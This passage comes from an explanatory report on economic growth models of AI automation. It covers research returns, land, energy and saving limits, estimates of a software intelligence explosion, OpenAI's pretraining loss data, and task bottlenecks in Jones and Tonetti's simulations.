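| Slower than research effort but faster than technology in general | Explosive growth, but later |
| Only fast enough to sustain exponential growth | Possibly faster growth, but no endless acceleration |

Historical data cannot show which row applies, because a lack of researchers was usually the tighter limit in the past. Trammell suggests giving progressively larger groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed period and seeing when adding more agents stops helping. This would separate the limits on parallel work from the rising difficulty of research, which are mixed together in historical data.

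Some differences between people and machines would raise the limit. AI agents can share code and experiment records without years of training, so switching from human to automated research could bring a large one-time gain. But copies of one model tend to approach problems in similar ways. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

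This seems the strongest objection to applying historical returns. It requires no new trend in the difficulty of research, and it matters most when the number of researchers rises much faster than ever before, which is the situation the models describe. It also fits Ord's point that technology cannot become infinite if each round of improvement takes some minimum time.

### Land and energy

Machines also need land, energy and raw materials. The supply of land is fixed, so land could replace people as the input that grows too slowly. Trammell and Korinek examine an economy in which machines do all the work and land earns 5 percent of income. If technology grows at a constant rate, output then grows 20 times as fast as technology, compared with only 1.5 times as fast in an economy where capital earns a third of income and labour the rest. With land as a limit, growth is therefore steady but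 very fast, instead of accelerating endlessly.

Even this limit disappears when machines also do all the research. Land enters the equations in the same way as a workforce of constant size, so growth is explosive if the combined income share of people and land is below r. If machines do all the work, that combined share is just land's 0.05, far below r's value of 0.32. Land does matter if people still do some of the production. With research fully automated, taking land's 5 percent out of capital's share raises the fraction of production that machines must do for explosive growth from 46 to 55 percent.

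These results assume that more machines can always make up for scarce land. If they cannot, the share of income going to land rises towards 100 percent and growth eventually stops. Trammell and Korinek think this limit is far off. Less than 5 percent of income goes to natural resources, with no clear upward trend, and people use energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight delivers it to the earth's surface.

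Energy use is still far below this limit, but if it rose with output by 30 percent a year, it would equal all the sunlight reaching Earth in a little over three decades. The limit is a strong reason to expect a growth explosion to end, though it gives little reason to doubt that one could begin.

### Saving and consumption

The loop also stops if people consume the extra output instead of investing it. How much they need to invest depends on what a machine worker costs. Erdil and Besiroglu calculated this for an economy with no technological progress, in which AI can do all human work. From estimates of how much computation the human brain performs, they put the cost of hardware equivalent to one worker at about $15,000. At that price, an economy that saved 20 percent of its output could grow by more than 30 percent a year, the threshold both they and Davidson use for explosive growth. If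 machines wore out quickly, at 30 percent a year, the economy would have to save about 40 percent to grow that fast, as some East Asian countries have done. If the brain performed ten times as much computation as they assumed, explosive growth would look unlikely at 2023 hardware prices.

Trammell and Korinek show that, under standard assumptions, growth keeps accelerating even though people might save less once they expect to be much richer. When machines can replace workers completely, the interest rate equals the number of new machines that a machine can build in a year. As machines improve, the interest rate keeps rising, which increases the reward for postponing consumption and keeps saving from falling fast enough to stop the acceleration.

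Their result has one exception. If people's desire for additional consumption fades quickly enough as they get richer, no interest rate will persuade them to keep investing. Hammond makes essentially the same argument without the mathematics. A day has only 24 hours and human senses can take in only so much, so a person who owns hundreds of cars cannot enjoy them all. Hammond argues that without people who want to buy the output, a boom in building machines would end like China's ghost cities, with more capacity than anyone can use.

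Hammond describes the car collector's cars as a form of saving, and people who cannot spend all their income tend to save the rest. Trammell and Korinek cite evidence that people who live mainly from capital save a larger share of their income than people who live mainly from wages. Automation moves income from wages to capital, so it could raise saving just when the loop needs more investment. Satiation would then limit how much people benefited from growth well before it limited growth itself.

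## AI research that improves AI

AI research has a shorter feedback loop than the economy as a whole. More efficient software lets the same chips run a larger number of automated researchers, so the research workforce can grow without more chips, people or economic output.

The loop in which AI research improves AI contributed about 1 to the economy-wide condition for explosive growth, which is roughly the threshold even without the other loops. The evidence for this figure is thin, and estimates range from well below 1 to well above it.

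### The loop with a fixed number of chips

Suppose that machines do all AI research and that the number of chips never changes. Research effort then rises in proportion to software quality, A, and the idea production function becomes

growth rate of A = constant × A^λ × A^(−β) = constant × A^(λ−β)

Better software adds researchers, which multiplies growth by the software level to the power λ, but it also makes the next improvement harder, which divides growth by that level to the power β. Progress accelerates if λ is larger than β (r above 1), stays exponential if they are equal (r = 1), and slows if λ is smaller (r below 1). Population growth does not appear in the equation.

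Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, calculate how quickly progress might accelerate. They use a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, which are averages of estimates for three fields of AI research. With these values, r is about 1.4 and each doubling of software quality takes 76 percent as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress is ten times as fast as today after about 17 months.

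A λ of 1.40 is hard to believe, because doubling the number of researchers would then make progress 2.6 times as fast, whereas duplicated work should keep λ at 1 or below. With the same r, the tenfold speed-up takes 17 months if λ is 1.40, 23 months if it is 1, and 44 months if it is 0.5. λ therefore has a large effect on how soon anyone would notice progress accelerating, although r determines whether it accelerates at all.

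The next table keeps λ at 1 and the first doubling at 4.5 months:

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Software quality after one year | After two years | Infinite at a finite date? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | twice as long | 3.7 times | 6 times | no |
| 0.83 | 15% longer | 5.3 times | 18 times | no |
| 1 | the same | 6.3 times | 40 times | no |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 7.9 times | 190 times | yes, after 41 months |
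| 1.89 | 28% shorter | 18 times | no finite value | yes, after 16 months |

Software progress can be fast even while it is slowing. With an r of 0.5, software still improves sixfold in two years. It would also be hard to tell from the first year whether r was 0.83 or 1.2, because current measurements can't reliably distinguish a fivefold improvement from an eightfold one.

The table leaves out the jump in research effort that full automation would bring. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips can generate about 10 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, per day. AI agents have used about 500,000 tokens on research tasks that take a person up to a working day, so the chips could do the daily work of about 20 million researchers. The true number could be ten times higher or lower, but even the low end is far more than the thousands of researchers that leading AI companies employ. Trammell's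 limit on parallel research could reduce how much of that work would be useful at once.

AI research is not yet fully automated. Chan and colleagues cite a report by Anthropic that AI completed 26 percent of the company's research and development work with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1 percent in March.

### Research inputs that grow faster than the population

Population growth of 0.7 percent a year is a very poor guide to the growth of AI research today. Total staff at the leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025, according to figures that Cunningham and colleagues collected. Measured as a continuous rate, staff growth has been more than 100 times as fast as population growth. The supply of AI chips has grown even faster.

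Staff numbers cannot keep growing at this rate. A company with 5,000 employees that grew 2.4-fold a year would have about 10 million in less than nine years, as many as there are full-time researchers in the world. The number of chips could keep growing for longer, but chips also require money and electricity.

Slow population growth would matter a great deal if the growth of staff and chips ended while people still did most of the research, because progress would slow within months. Suppose that λ and β are both 1, that software quality is tripling every year, and that research effort suddenly starts growing by only 0.7 percent a year. Software would improve at about 70 percent a year after one year, 19 percent after five years and 10 percent after ten, and the rate would keep falling toward 0.7 percent.

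Full automation before that point changes the outcome. With an r above 1, software progress accelerates on the existing chips. With an r below 1, it still needs growth from outside, but the loop amplifies whatever growth there is. Research effort then grows at the rate of computing power plus the rate of software quality, so on a balanced path

growth of A = growth of computing power × r / (1 − r)

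With an r of 0.83, software improves about five times as fast as computing power grows, so computing power growth of only 5 percent a year would sustain software growth of about 25 percent a year.

### Estimates of the returns to software research

The usual way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort, which works if growth is roughly balanced. In 2024, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho applied statistical methods to historical data and estimated an r of 0.83 for computer chess. In 2025, Ho and Whitfill estimated r for several fields of AI, measuring research effort by the number of people who had published papers in each field. Eth and Davidson, also in 2025, compared the doubling times of efficiency in different fields with the growth of inputs and estimated that r was between 1 and 4. Davidson and Houlden based their estimate on computer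 vision.

Karthik Tadepalli of the research organisation GovAI compares these figures with a new estimate in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*:

| Estimate | Field | Central r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Eth and Davidson | several | none given | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
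| Ho and Whitfill | computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Tadepalli | mainly language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

If λ is 1, an r near 1 means a β near 1, so each doubling of efficiency takes about twice as much research effort as the last. That increase is much smaller than the 8.6-fold increase for the US economy, but larger than the 15 percent increase for chip density.

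Most of the ranges include 1, so they do not settle whether the loop would accelerate or fade. Much of the disagreement is about how fast software has improved. Tadepalli combines four measurements. The last column below divides each of them by the growth rate of research staff, about 2.4-fold a year:

| What researchers measured | Improvement per year | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of running open models at a fixed score on a science test, without hardware gains | 3.2-fold | 1.4 |
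| Computing power to train a language model to a fixed performance | 2.7-fold | 1.2 |
| Computing power to train an image classifier to a fixed performance | 2.5-fold | 1.1 |
| Language-model gains that do not depend on scale | 1.1-fold | 0.1 |

The compute needed to run a model is the most relevant measure for the feedback loop, because it determines how many automated researchers can run on a chip. However, the data on it cover only a few models over about a year and a half. Most published estimates of r instead use training efficiency, which does not translate directly into a number of researchers.

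Other errors run in both directions. Most estimates leave out improvements made after the main training run, such as better use of tools, so the estimates are probably too low. A count of published authors may include people who contributed little or miss people in neighbouring fields who contributed a lot. Such miscounting biases r only if the number of people wrongly included or left out grew at a different rate from the number of other contributors.

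### Why staff and computing power are hard to separate

The strength of the feedback loop depends on how much more progress additional researchers would make with a fixed number of chips. Historical data cannot show this directly, because the numbers of researchers and chips have grown together. If the number of researchers and the computing power for their experiments both triple every year, the data fit equally well whether people or chips are responsible for the progress. Dividing progress by the growth in researchers alone attributes all of it to people.

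Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that researchers' salaries make up around a third of the cost of developing AI models. A rough correction based on this estimate gives labour a weight of one third and computing power, growing 3.3-fold a year, a weight of two thirds. Total research effort has then grown about 3-fold a year instead of 2.4-fold. This lowers Tadepalli's central r from 1.07 to 0.85, which is below the threshold of 1, so the model predicts that progress will fade instead of accelerating.

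Growth in computing power also affects the measured improvement in software, because some inventions help mainly large models. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains when training uses a lot of computing power and relatively small gains when it uses little. Gundlach and co-authors (last row of the table above) retrained older designs with and without particular inventions. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but attributed a factor of about 2,700 to changes whose benefit depends on scale. Small models would have received only the remaining 2.6-fold gain over those eleven years.

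Taken at face value, this would mean that software research achieves little once computing power stops growing. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may instead have found inventions that suit large models because they expected to train them. With a fixed number of chips, researchers would have had a reason to look for other inventions, though nobody knows how many exist.

### Experiments that need computing power

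An AI researcher's idea is worth little until someone tests it, and tests use a lot of chips. By one estimate, OpenAI used 10 percent of its research computing power in 2024 for final training runs and the other 90 percent for experiments. A million automated researchers sharing today's chips might spend most of their time waiting for results.

Better software partly solves this problem, because a twofold gain in training efficiency lets the same chips test twice as many models of a given size. But if tests are informative only when the test models keep pace with the best current models, each test must grow as fast as efficiency improves, and the number of tests stays the same. With the correction above, r would be 0.85 if small tests remain good enough, because labour and experiments would both expand with software quality. If tests have to keep pace, only labour, a third of the research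 input, would expand, and r would be about 0.28, so growth would fade quickly.

Both figures assume that additional labour can partly replace experiments. Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how easily labour can replace them, using changes in the relative prices of researchers and chips. Their results range from almost no substitution to fairly easy substitution, depending on the assumptions. Chan and colleagues conclude that, on the limited data available, a software explosion is impossible if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. They add that researchers can already predict some results for large models from very small ones, and that automated researchers might get better at this.

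Companies could largely resolve the question themselves. Cunningham and colleagues suggest randomly assigning teams different amounts of labour and computing power. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the computing power or both.

### How much each new model speeds up research

Before research is fully automated, the loop depends on how much a better model helps the people who use it. Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI progress keeps speeding up with no growth in human labour, computing power or other outside inputs. In their model, this happens if

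r × (effect of capability on research effort) × (effect of efficiency on capability) > 1

The Epoch Capabilities Index measures AI capability by combining scores on many benchmarks. Past models suggest that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. With an r of 1, efficiency can keep doubling at the same pace only if research effort doubles too. For the acceleration to sustain itself, a gain of 4.5 points therefore has to double research effort, or raise it by roughly 15 percent per point. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to the newer model would have to raise research productivity by at least 15 percent.

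The actual effect seems to have been smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown any benefit from AI in software engineering. In 2026 Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them about four times as productive, which is a gain of 9 percent per point, compounded over the 16 points. Reaching the threshold would have required a roughly tenfold gain.

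Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is an overestimate. A survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4- to 2-fold, and a twofold gain would mean about 4 percent per point. But they also expect the effect to be rising, and an average over more than a year would hide any recent increase.

The threshold also depends on r, which they set to 1 by assuming that efficiency and research effort both triple every year. With Ho and Whitfill's r of 1.89 for language models, the threshold would fall from 15 to about 8 percent, so 9 percent would be enough. With the r of 0.83 from computer chess, it would rise to between 18 and 19 percent. The calculation therefore organises the evidence well, but it is weak proof that the loop is still below the threshold.

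### Efficiency and capability

Tadepalli argues that extra copies of a weak AI cannot replace a better one, just as no number of first-year students could have replaced Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* therefore separates efficiency, the amount of work AI does per chip on tasks it can perform, from capability, the share of research tasks it can perform at all. In its model, chips and human labour are fixed, tasks are hard to substitute for one another, and progress accelerates only if the returns to research are above 1 for both efficiency and capability.

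If only efficiency improves quickly, the tasks that still require humans limit the pace of research. If only capability improves quickly, a fixed amount of AI labour must be spread across more and more tasks.

Tadepalli estimates capability using the time horizon, a measure by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR. It is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes in half of its attempts. The horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46 percent of that growth to software. If research tasks have the same distribution of lengths as METR's test tasks, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 percent of the work that people still do.

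This gives central estimates of 3.45 for the returns to capability and 1.07 for the returns to efficiency. Both exceed 1 in 49 percent of simulations that draw each input from its range of uncertainty. Tadepalli warns against reading that figure as the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs.

The result about efficiency is more useful. Efficiency has the lower returns in 80 percent of cases, and uncertainty about how fast it improves matters more than uncertainty about all the other inputs combined. None of the cases in the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress accelerate, while 85 percent of those in the fastest fifth do. But the model does not account for experiments that need computing power, and it counts only staff as past research effort. Both omissions may make acceleration look more likely than it is.

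### How long each round takes

According to Ord, models in which A stands for efficiency describe a "labour explosion" rather than an intelligence explosion, because in them AI research produces more workers but not smarter ones. Ord regards this as a lower bound on what could happen, since AI researchers could also work on increasing intelligence.

Some rounds of AI research are slow, so Ord's earlier point about the minimum length of each round matters here. Redesigning the software tools around a model can take seconds, improving pretraining takes months, and developing a successor to today's chip-making technology could take decades. In the fastest row of the first table, the third doubling would take ten weeks, but training a leading model can take three months or more. Companies can improve a model without retraining it, and more efficient training shortens the runs, but Ord doubts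 that fast improvements to a small part of the system could continue for long by themselves.

He expects growth to pass through several phases. At first it is exponential, at a rate set by the speed of human research. Automation then shortens the rounds, which raises the growth rate. Once the rounds cannot get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again at a much higher rate, until software approaches some ceiling.

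Acceleration can also stall because AI speeds up only part of the work. In an example by Cunningham and colleagues, training requires two processes, each of which uses half the compute at first. If AI improves only one of them, even an infinite improvement just doubles overall efficiency.

As with the hardware loop, faster progress might not spread to the rest of the economy, because AI may become very good at tasks whose results a computer can check, such as making code run faster, but improve slowly at others.

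### OpenAI's pretraining record

In November 2026 OpenAI published data that seem to show AI progress accelerating. During pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict text. Its loss measures how badly it predicts, and is the logarithm of a quantity called perplexity. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released the figures to propose perplexity as a shared measure for safety standards.

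*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. The yearly improvement in perplexity rose from about 2 percent to about 14 percent.

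The timing fits the view that AI has begun to speed up AI research, but it also fits a simpler explanation. *gw's Shortform* (2026), a series of forum comments, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. On this account, when OpenAI solved the problem around March 2026, it gained the benefit of two years of ordinary human research at once, and it had plenty of unused computing power for larger runs. gw does not claim to know that this is true, only that other explanations should have to beat it. Such a one-time catch-up could look much like the start of a lasting acceleration for the first few months.

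Loss also leaves out much of what makes models useful. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which publishes Anthropic's loss figures, Kaplan (2026) points out that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to solve problems and write code. According to Lorica (2026) in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Slow progress in loss before 2026 therefore did not mean slow progress in AI.

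Broader measures of capability do not show the 2026 break. METR's hypothesis, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), is that models differ in how well they use longer answers. Capabilities did speed up at other times. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, nostalgebraist observes that progress roughly doubled in speed at OpenAI in 2024 and at Anthropic in late 2025. OpenAI's acceleration came before coding agents were good enough to explain it, so nostalgebraist suspects instead that the two companies began large-scale reinforcement learning at different times. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also links faster progress to several simultaneous changes, including more reinforcement learning and more computing power for running models. Progress did not accelerate on one of its four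 measures, a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools.

Growth equals research productivity times research effort, so faster progress alone does not show that research has become easier. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power that runs coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, but nobody outside the company knows how much this added to total research effort. Suppose the growth rate of software quality rose sevenfold. If research effort rose tenfold over the same period, research productivity fell by 30 percent, which means research was still getting harder. If effort rose only fivefold, productivity rose by 40 percent. Researchers cannot tell from loss figures which case is right, or even separate the effect of better software from that of larger training runs. To do so, they would need OpenAI to publish the computing power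 used to train each model and the amount of research that went into it.

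## Tasks that stay with people and hold growth back

Most of the conditions for explosive growth so far assume an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 1, so that enough machine work can make up for any shortage of human work. With σ below 1, the scarcest task limits output. As long as machines cannot do some necessary tasks, people's slow improvement at those tasks can then hold back the economy, even if the machines improve fast.

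### Two tasks that need each other

Imagine a laboratory that analyses data and runs experiments, and spends the same amount on each. Machines do the analysis and people run the experiments. If analysis, experiments and output all start at 1, the usual formula for combining the two tasks is

output = [½ × analysis^((σ−1)/σ) + ½ × experiments^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

At σ = 0.5 the inner exponents are −1, and the formula simplifies to

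output = 2 / (1/analysis + 1/experiments)

Ten times as much analysis with the same number of experiments gives 2/(0.1 + 1), or 1.82 times the output. No amount of analysis alone can more than double output.

| Amount of analysis | Output at σ = 1 | Output at σ = 0.5 | Output at σ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.41 | 1.33 | 1.25 |
| 10 times | 3.2 | 1.82 | 1.34 |
| 1,000 times | 32 | 2.00 | 1.35 |
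| Unlimited | unlimited | 2 | 1.35 |

A task's price also falls as the task becomes more abundant. When the elasticity of substitution between analysis and experiments (σ) is 0.5, a tenfold increase in analysis cuts its share of the value of output from a half to 9 percent, and the rest goes to the people who run the experiments.

Economists call the scarce tasks bottlenecks or weak links. Jones (2026) observes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that a desktop computer gives its owner 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s, yet nobody is 100 million times as productive. A computer inverts a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. Jones adds that weak links delay the benefits of AI but not the harm, since an attack on a single link, such as the financial system, can do great damage.

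In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that we should stop training radiologists. Jones notes in the slides for a May 2026 talk that there are now more radiologists and they earn more, because they do more than read scans.

### Infinite productivity in part of the economy

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) extend the formula above to many tasks and derive how much output would rise if machines became infinitely good at some of them and everything else stayed the same.

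Raising both sides of the formula to the power (σ−1)/σ turns the right-hand side into a sum with one term for each task. In a competitive market, each term's share of the sum equals the task's share of total costs. Because the exponent is negative, a task's term shrinks to zero as its output grows without limit. If the tasks that become infinitely productive have a combined cost share s, then 1−s of the sum remains. Undoing the exponent shows that output is multiplied by

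(1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Software makes up about 2 percent of the US economy. At σ = 0.5, infinitely productive software would therefore raise output by only about 2 percent. Jones and Tonetti also consider all cognitive work, meaning anything a remote worker can do with a computer, and assume that it earns a third of national income. At σ = 0.3, the formula gives a 19 percent gain in output, though they report 18 percent.

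| Cost share of the infinitely productive tasks | Gain at σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 percent (software) | 0.5% | 0.9% | 2% | 6% |
| One third (cognitive work) | 11% | 19% | 50% | 238% |
| One half | 19% | 35% | 100% | 700% |

As σ approaches 1, every gain in the table grows without limit. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) is a summary of Jones's essay by the managing editor of the journal that published the essay. It also reports a gain of 19 percent, but for half of all inputs, which matches a σ of 0.2.

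These gains would be larger in the model if people changed jobs, because the formula keeps the amount of work on all other tasks fixed. If the displaced cognitive workers all moved to the remaining human tasks and were as good at them as the people already there, the work done on those tasks would double, and the gain at σ = 0.3 would be about 48 percent instead of 19. That is still far from infinite, and retraining half the workforce would take a long time.

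Benjamin Jones, who wrote the 2017 paper on AI and growth with Aghion and Charles Jones, applied the idea of cost shares to research in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025). According to Charles Jones and Tonetti, the paper suggests that bottlenecks may limit growth even when AI automates research. By the formula above, if machines became infinitely good at tasks that account for half of research costs, research effort would double at σ = 0.5. With an r of 0.32, technology would eventually be 25 percent higher. At σ = 0.3, it would be only 10 percent higher.

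The value of σ therefore matters a great deal, but nobody has measured it directly. Jones and Tonetti cite a survey of studies that puts the elasticity between capital and labour at about 0.3 on average, and newer estimates between 0.4 and 0.7. They treat these as upper limits for σ because firms also give more tasks to machines when wages rise, which makes machines look like better substitutes for people than they are within a fixed set of tasks. They use 0.3 in their own calculations.

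The share of US business income going to owners of computers is further evidence for a low σ. It rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s, then fell to 3.0 percent, even though computing power grew explosively and computers spread to more tasks. If abundant computation could easily replace everything else, the share should have risen. But this evidence comes from computers that could do only a narrow range of tasks.

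### How fast machines and people have improved

Jones and Tonetti measure machines and people task by task to find out how automation has affected growth so far. In their model, either machines or people can do each task, and firms switch to machines when machines become cheaper.

When a task switches from people to machines, the two cost the same, so the switch doesn't immediately raise productivity. The gain comes later, because productivity at the task then grows as fast as the machines improve. This matters for wages because the worker loses the task at once, while the economy gains little until the machine is much better than the worker was. AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* (2026), a commentary by Benjamin Jones, therefore argues that automation could be good for workers only if it vastly outperforms them.

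In the model, productivity growth has two parts:

productivity growth = (human improvement + other sources) + capital share × (machine improvement − human improvement)

Official statistics cover productivity growth and the capital share, but not how many tasks machines do. Jones and Tonetti therefore used Deep Research, a tool in OpenAI's ChatGPT that searches the literature and writes reports. They had it list at least 100 essential tasks for each sector, such as attaching tyres in car production, and estimate how far machines had taken over each task in each decade. Averaged over all tasks, the estimated share of work done by machines in private business was 33 percent in 1950, 55 percent in 1975, 72 percent in 2000 and 81 percent in 2023. Machines took over an average of about 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year.

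With σ at 0.3, this pace of automation implies that people improved very little. When machines take over tasks, the same workforce concentrates on fewer, which raises the effective supply of labour per task. An automation rate of 1.7 percent adds 1.7/(1−0.3), or about 2.4 percentage points a year, to the growth of that supply. The measured total was only 2.3 points, leaving about −0.1 for human improvement and all other sources. Productivity still grew by 1.2 percent a year, so the remaining 1.3 points must have come from machines improving faster than people. Dividing 1.3 by the capital share of 0.35 gives a gap between machine and human improvement of about 3.6 points a year, after allowing for rounding.

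Jones and Tonetti repeated the calculation for five sectors. They also asked how much productivity growth would have disappeared if machines had kept improving but had taken over no new tasks after a given year:

| Sector | Human tasks automated, percent a year | Productivity growth, percent a year | Minimum gap between machines and people, points a year | Growth lost without new automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
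| Private business | 1.7 | 1.2 | 3.6 | 87% (after 1950) |
| Agriculture | 2.0 | 3.3 | 3.2 | 28% (after 1950) |
| Computers | 4.2 | 12.8 | 9.5 | 20% (after 1987) |
| Motor vehicles | 2.4 | 1.7 | 5.5 | 57% (after 1987) |
| Retail trade | 1.6 | 1.7 | 8.5 | 50% (after 1987) |
| Software | 3.2 | 1.8 | 3.8 | 50% (after 1987) |

The gap is at least 3 points in every sector. Without new automation, machines would have kept improving at tasks that mattered less and less, and the capital share in private business would have fallen from 35 percent to almost nothing.

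The gaps are minimums because Jones and Tonetti assume that firms tend to automate the tasks that use the most labour. This fits Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks hard for people, such as arithmetic, tend to be easy for machines, and vice versa. It also seems plausible that people have improved slowly, since a graduate without a computer is probably not much better at inverting matrices today than in 1950.

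The reliance on ChatGPT is harder to defend. If the true automation rate were half of ChatGPT's estimate, the gap in private business would shrink from 3.6 points to 0.1, and the gap in software would turn negative. In a January 2026 draft, Jones and Tonetti called this measurement the key "weak link" in their results. The gap was at least 5 points in that draft, against 3 in the March version. Their estimate of how much past growth came from automation also changed, from essentially all of it in January to 87 percent in March. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk they gave in February, puts it at around half. The direction of the result is believable, since machines have clearly improved faster than people, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

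### Two simulated futures

For their projections, Jones and Tonetti combine these measurements with an idea production function in which β is 3 and λ is 1, and they assume the population grows by 1 percent a year. New ideas make machines much better at every task and people slightly better. Machines then take over more tasks, output rises, and a constant share of it pays for more research. Since research uses the same mix of machines and people as the rest of the economy, automating production also automates research.

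They run the model with two sets of values. In one, AI continues the historical pattern of the whole private business sector. In the other, it makes every machine in the economy improve as fast as those in the computer industry:

| | AI continues past patterns | All machines improve as in the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between machine and human improvement | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
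| Growth of income per person at the start | 2% | 4.2% |
| Later growth | 2.5% by 2075 | over 6% by 2030, almost 10% by 2040 |
| Eventual result if the human share of tasks shrinks towards zero | 19% a year | infinite income around 2060 |

If past patterns continue, income per person in 2060 is only 13 percent higher than it would be if growth stayed at 2 percent, a gain equal to less than seven years of ordinary growth. In the updated simulations in Jones's slides from May, growth in this case is about a tenth of a percentage point faster. In the fast case, growth reaches 13 percent, and it does so by 2040 according to Bayesian Investor, a blog that discusses a later version of the paper.

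The dates in the fast case show what would have followed if every machine had suddenly begun to improve like a computer. They are not forecasts, because the simulated economy already grows by 4.2 percent a year at the start, about twice the historical US rate. If the switch to computer-like improvement came later, the dates would be later too.

### Why growth of 19 percent takes so long to arrive

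The eventual results depend on a measure of increasing returns that Jones and Tonetti call Φ (capital phi, unrelated to the φ in the idea production function). Suppose that output rises by 1 percent. Research spending then also rises by 1 percent, which eventually brings r percent more ideas. These raise the productivity of people and machines, and the extra output pays for more machines. Φ is the percentage by which output rises again after one trip around this loop:

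Φ = r × [human effect + machine effect × capital share/(1 − capital share)]

A 1 percent increase in ideas makes people 0.5 percent more productive at each task. It makes machines 4.13 percent more productive in the slow case, where past patterns continue, and 9.96 percent more productive in the fast case. With an r of one third and a capital share of about 0.36, Φ is 0.95 in the slow case and 2.06 in the fast case.

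If Φ is below 1, the extra output gets smaller on each trip around the loop. Population growth of n adds Φ × n to income growth on the first trip, Φ² × n on the next, and so on. The sum gives the long-run rate:

growth of income per person = Φ × n / (1 − Φ)

At Φ = 0.95, income growth is 19 times the population growth rate. Population growth of 1 percent a year therefore supports income growth of 19 percent, and population growth of 0.7 percent supports 13.3 percent. These rates are very high for a semi-endogenous model, about sixty times what the formula r × n gives.

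But the economy takes generations to approach them. If λ is 1 and the capital stock keeps pace with output, the growth rate itself changes each year by

percentage change in the growth rate = n − β × (1 − Φ) × growth of ideas

With ideas growing by 1 percent a year and the population by 0.7 percent, the growth rate would rise by 0.55 percent of its own value each year (0.7 − 3 × 0.05 × 1), for example from 2 percent to 2.01 percent. Getting halfway to 13.3 percent would take about 250 years, and longer if capital lagged behind.

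When Φ is exactly 1 and the population is growing, income stays finite at every date. The last term of the formula for the change in growth disappears, so the growth rate rises by at most n percent of its own level each year. This is the double-exponential growth that other models produce at the threshold. Jones and Tonetti write that growth explodes in this case, because 1 − Φ is zero and the long-run rate has no finite value, but income becomes infinite at a finite date only when Φ is above 1.

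Even then, bottlenecks cause delay. A simplified equation with the fast case's Φ of 2.06 and starting growth of 4.2 percent reaches infinity after 23 years. The full simulation takes about 40 years because people still do some of the tasks.

The slow case is so close to the threshold that small errors decide which side it falls on. Jones and Tonetti give an approximation for Φ that uses only observable rates:

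Φ ≈ [human improvement + automation rate/(1 − σ)] / growth of total output

For the slow case this is (0.5 + 1.7/0.7)/3, or about 0.98. A σ of 0.2 would lower it to 0.88 and the long-run growth rate to 7 percent, while a σ of 0.5 would raise it to 1.3. Growth becomes explosive when σ exceeds about 0.32. The slow acceleration over the next few decades is therefore a much more robust result than the long-run growth rate of 19 percent.

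### Three possible endings

The simulations can end in three ways, depending on how good machines eventually become at the tasks that are hardest for them:

| What happens to human tasks | Capital's share of income | Growth in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Machines take over all of them by some date | rises to 100% | explosive |
| People always keep some, such as 3 percent | falls to zero | falls to the rate at which people improve, 0.5% a year |
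| The human share shrinks towards zero but never reaches it | settles near 36% | depends on Φ |

If people always keep 3 percent of tasks, machine work becomes so plentiful that it costs almost nothing, and nearly all income goes to the people doing those tasks. Jones and Tonetti suggest that people may keep doing some kinds of work for at least several decades, including caring overnight for a confused patient with dementia, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten classroom.

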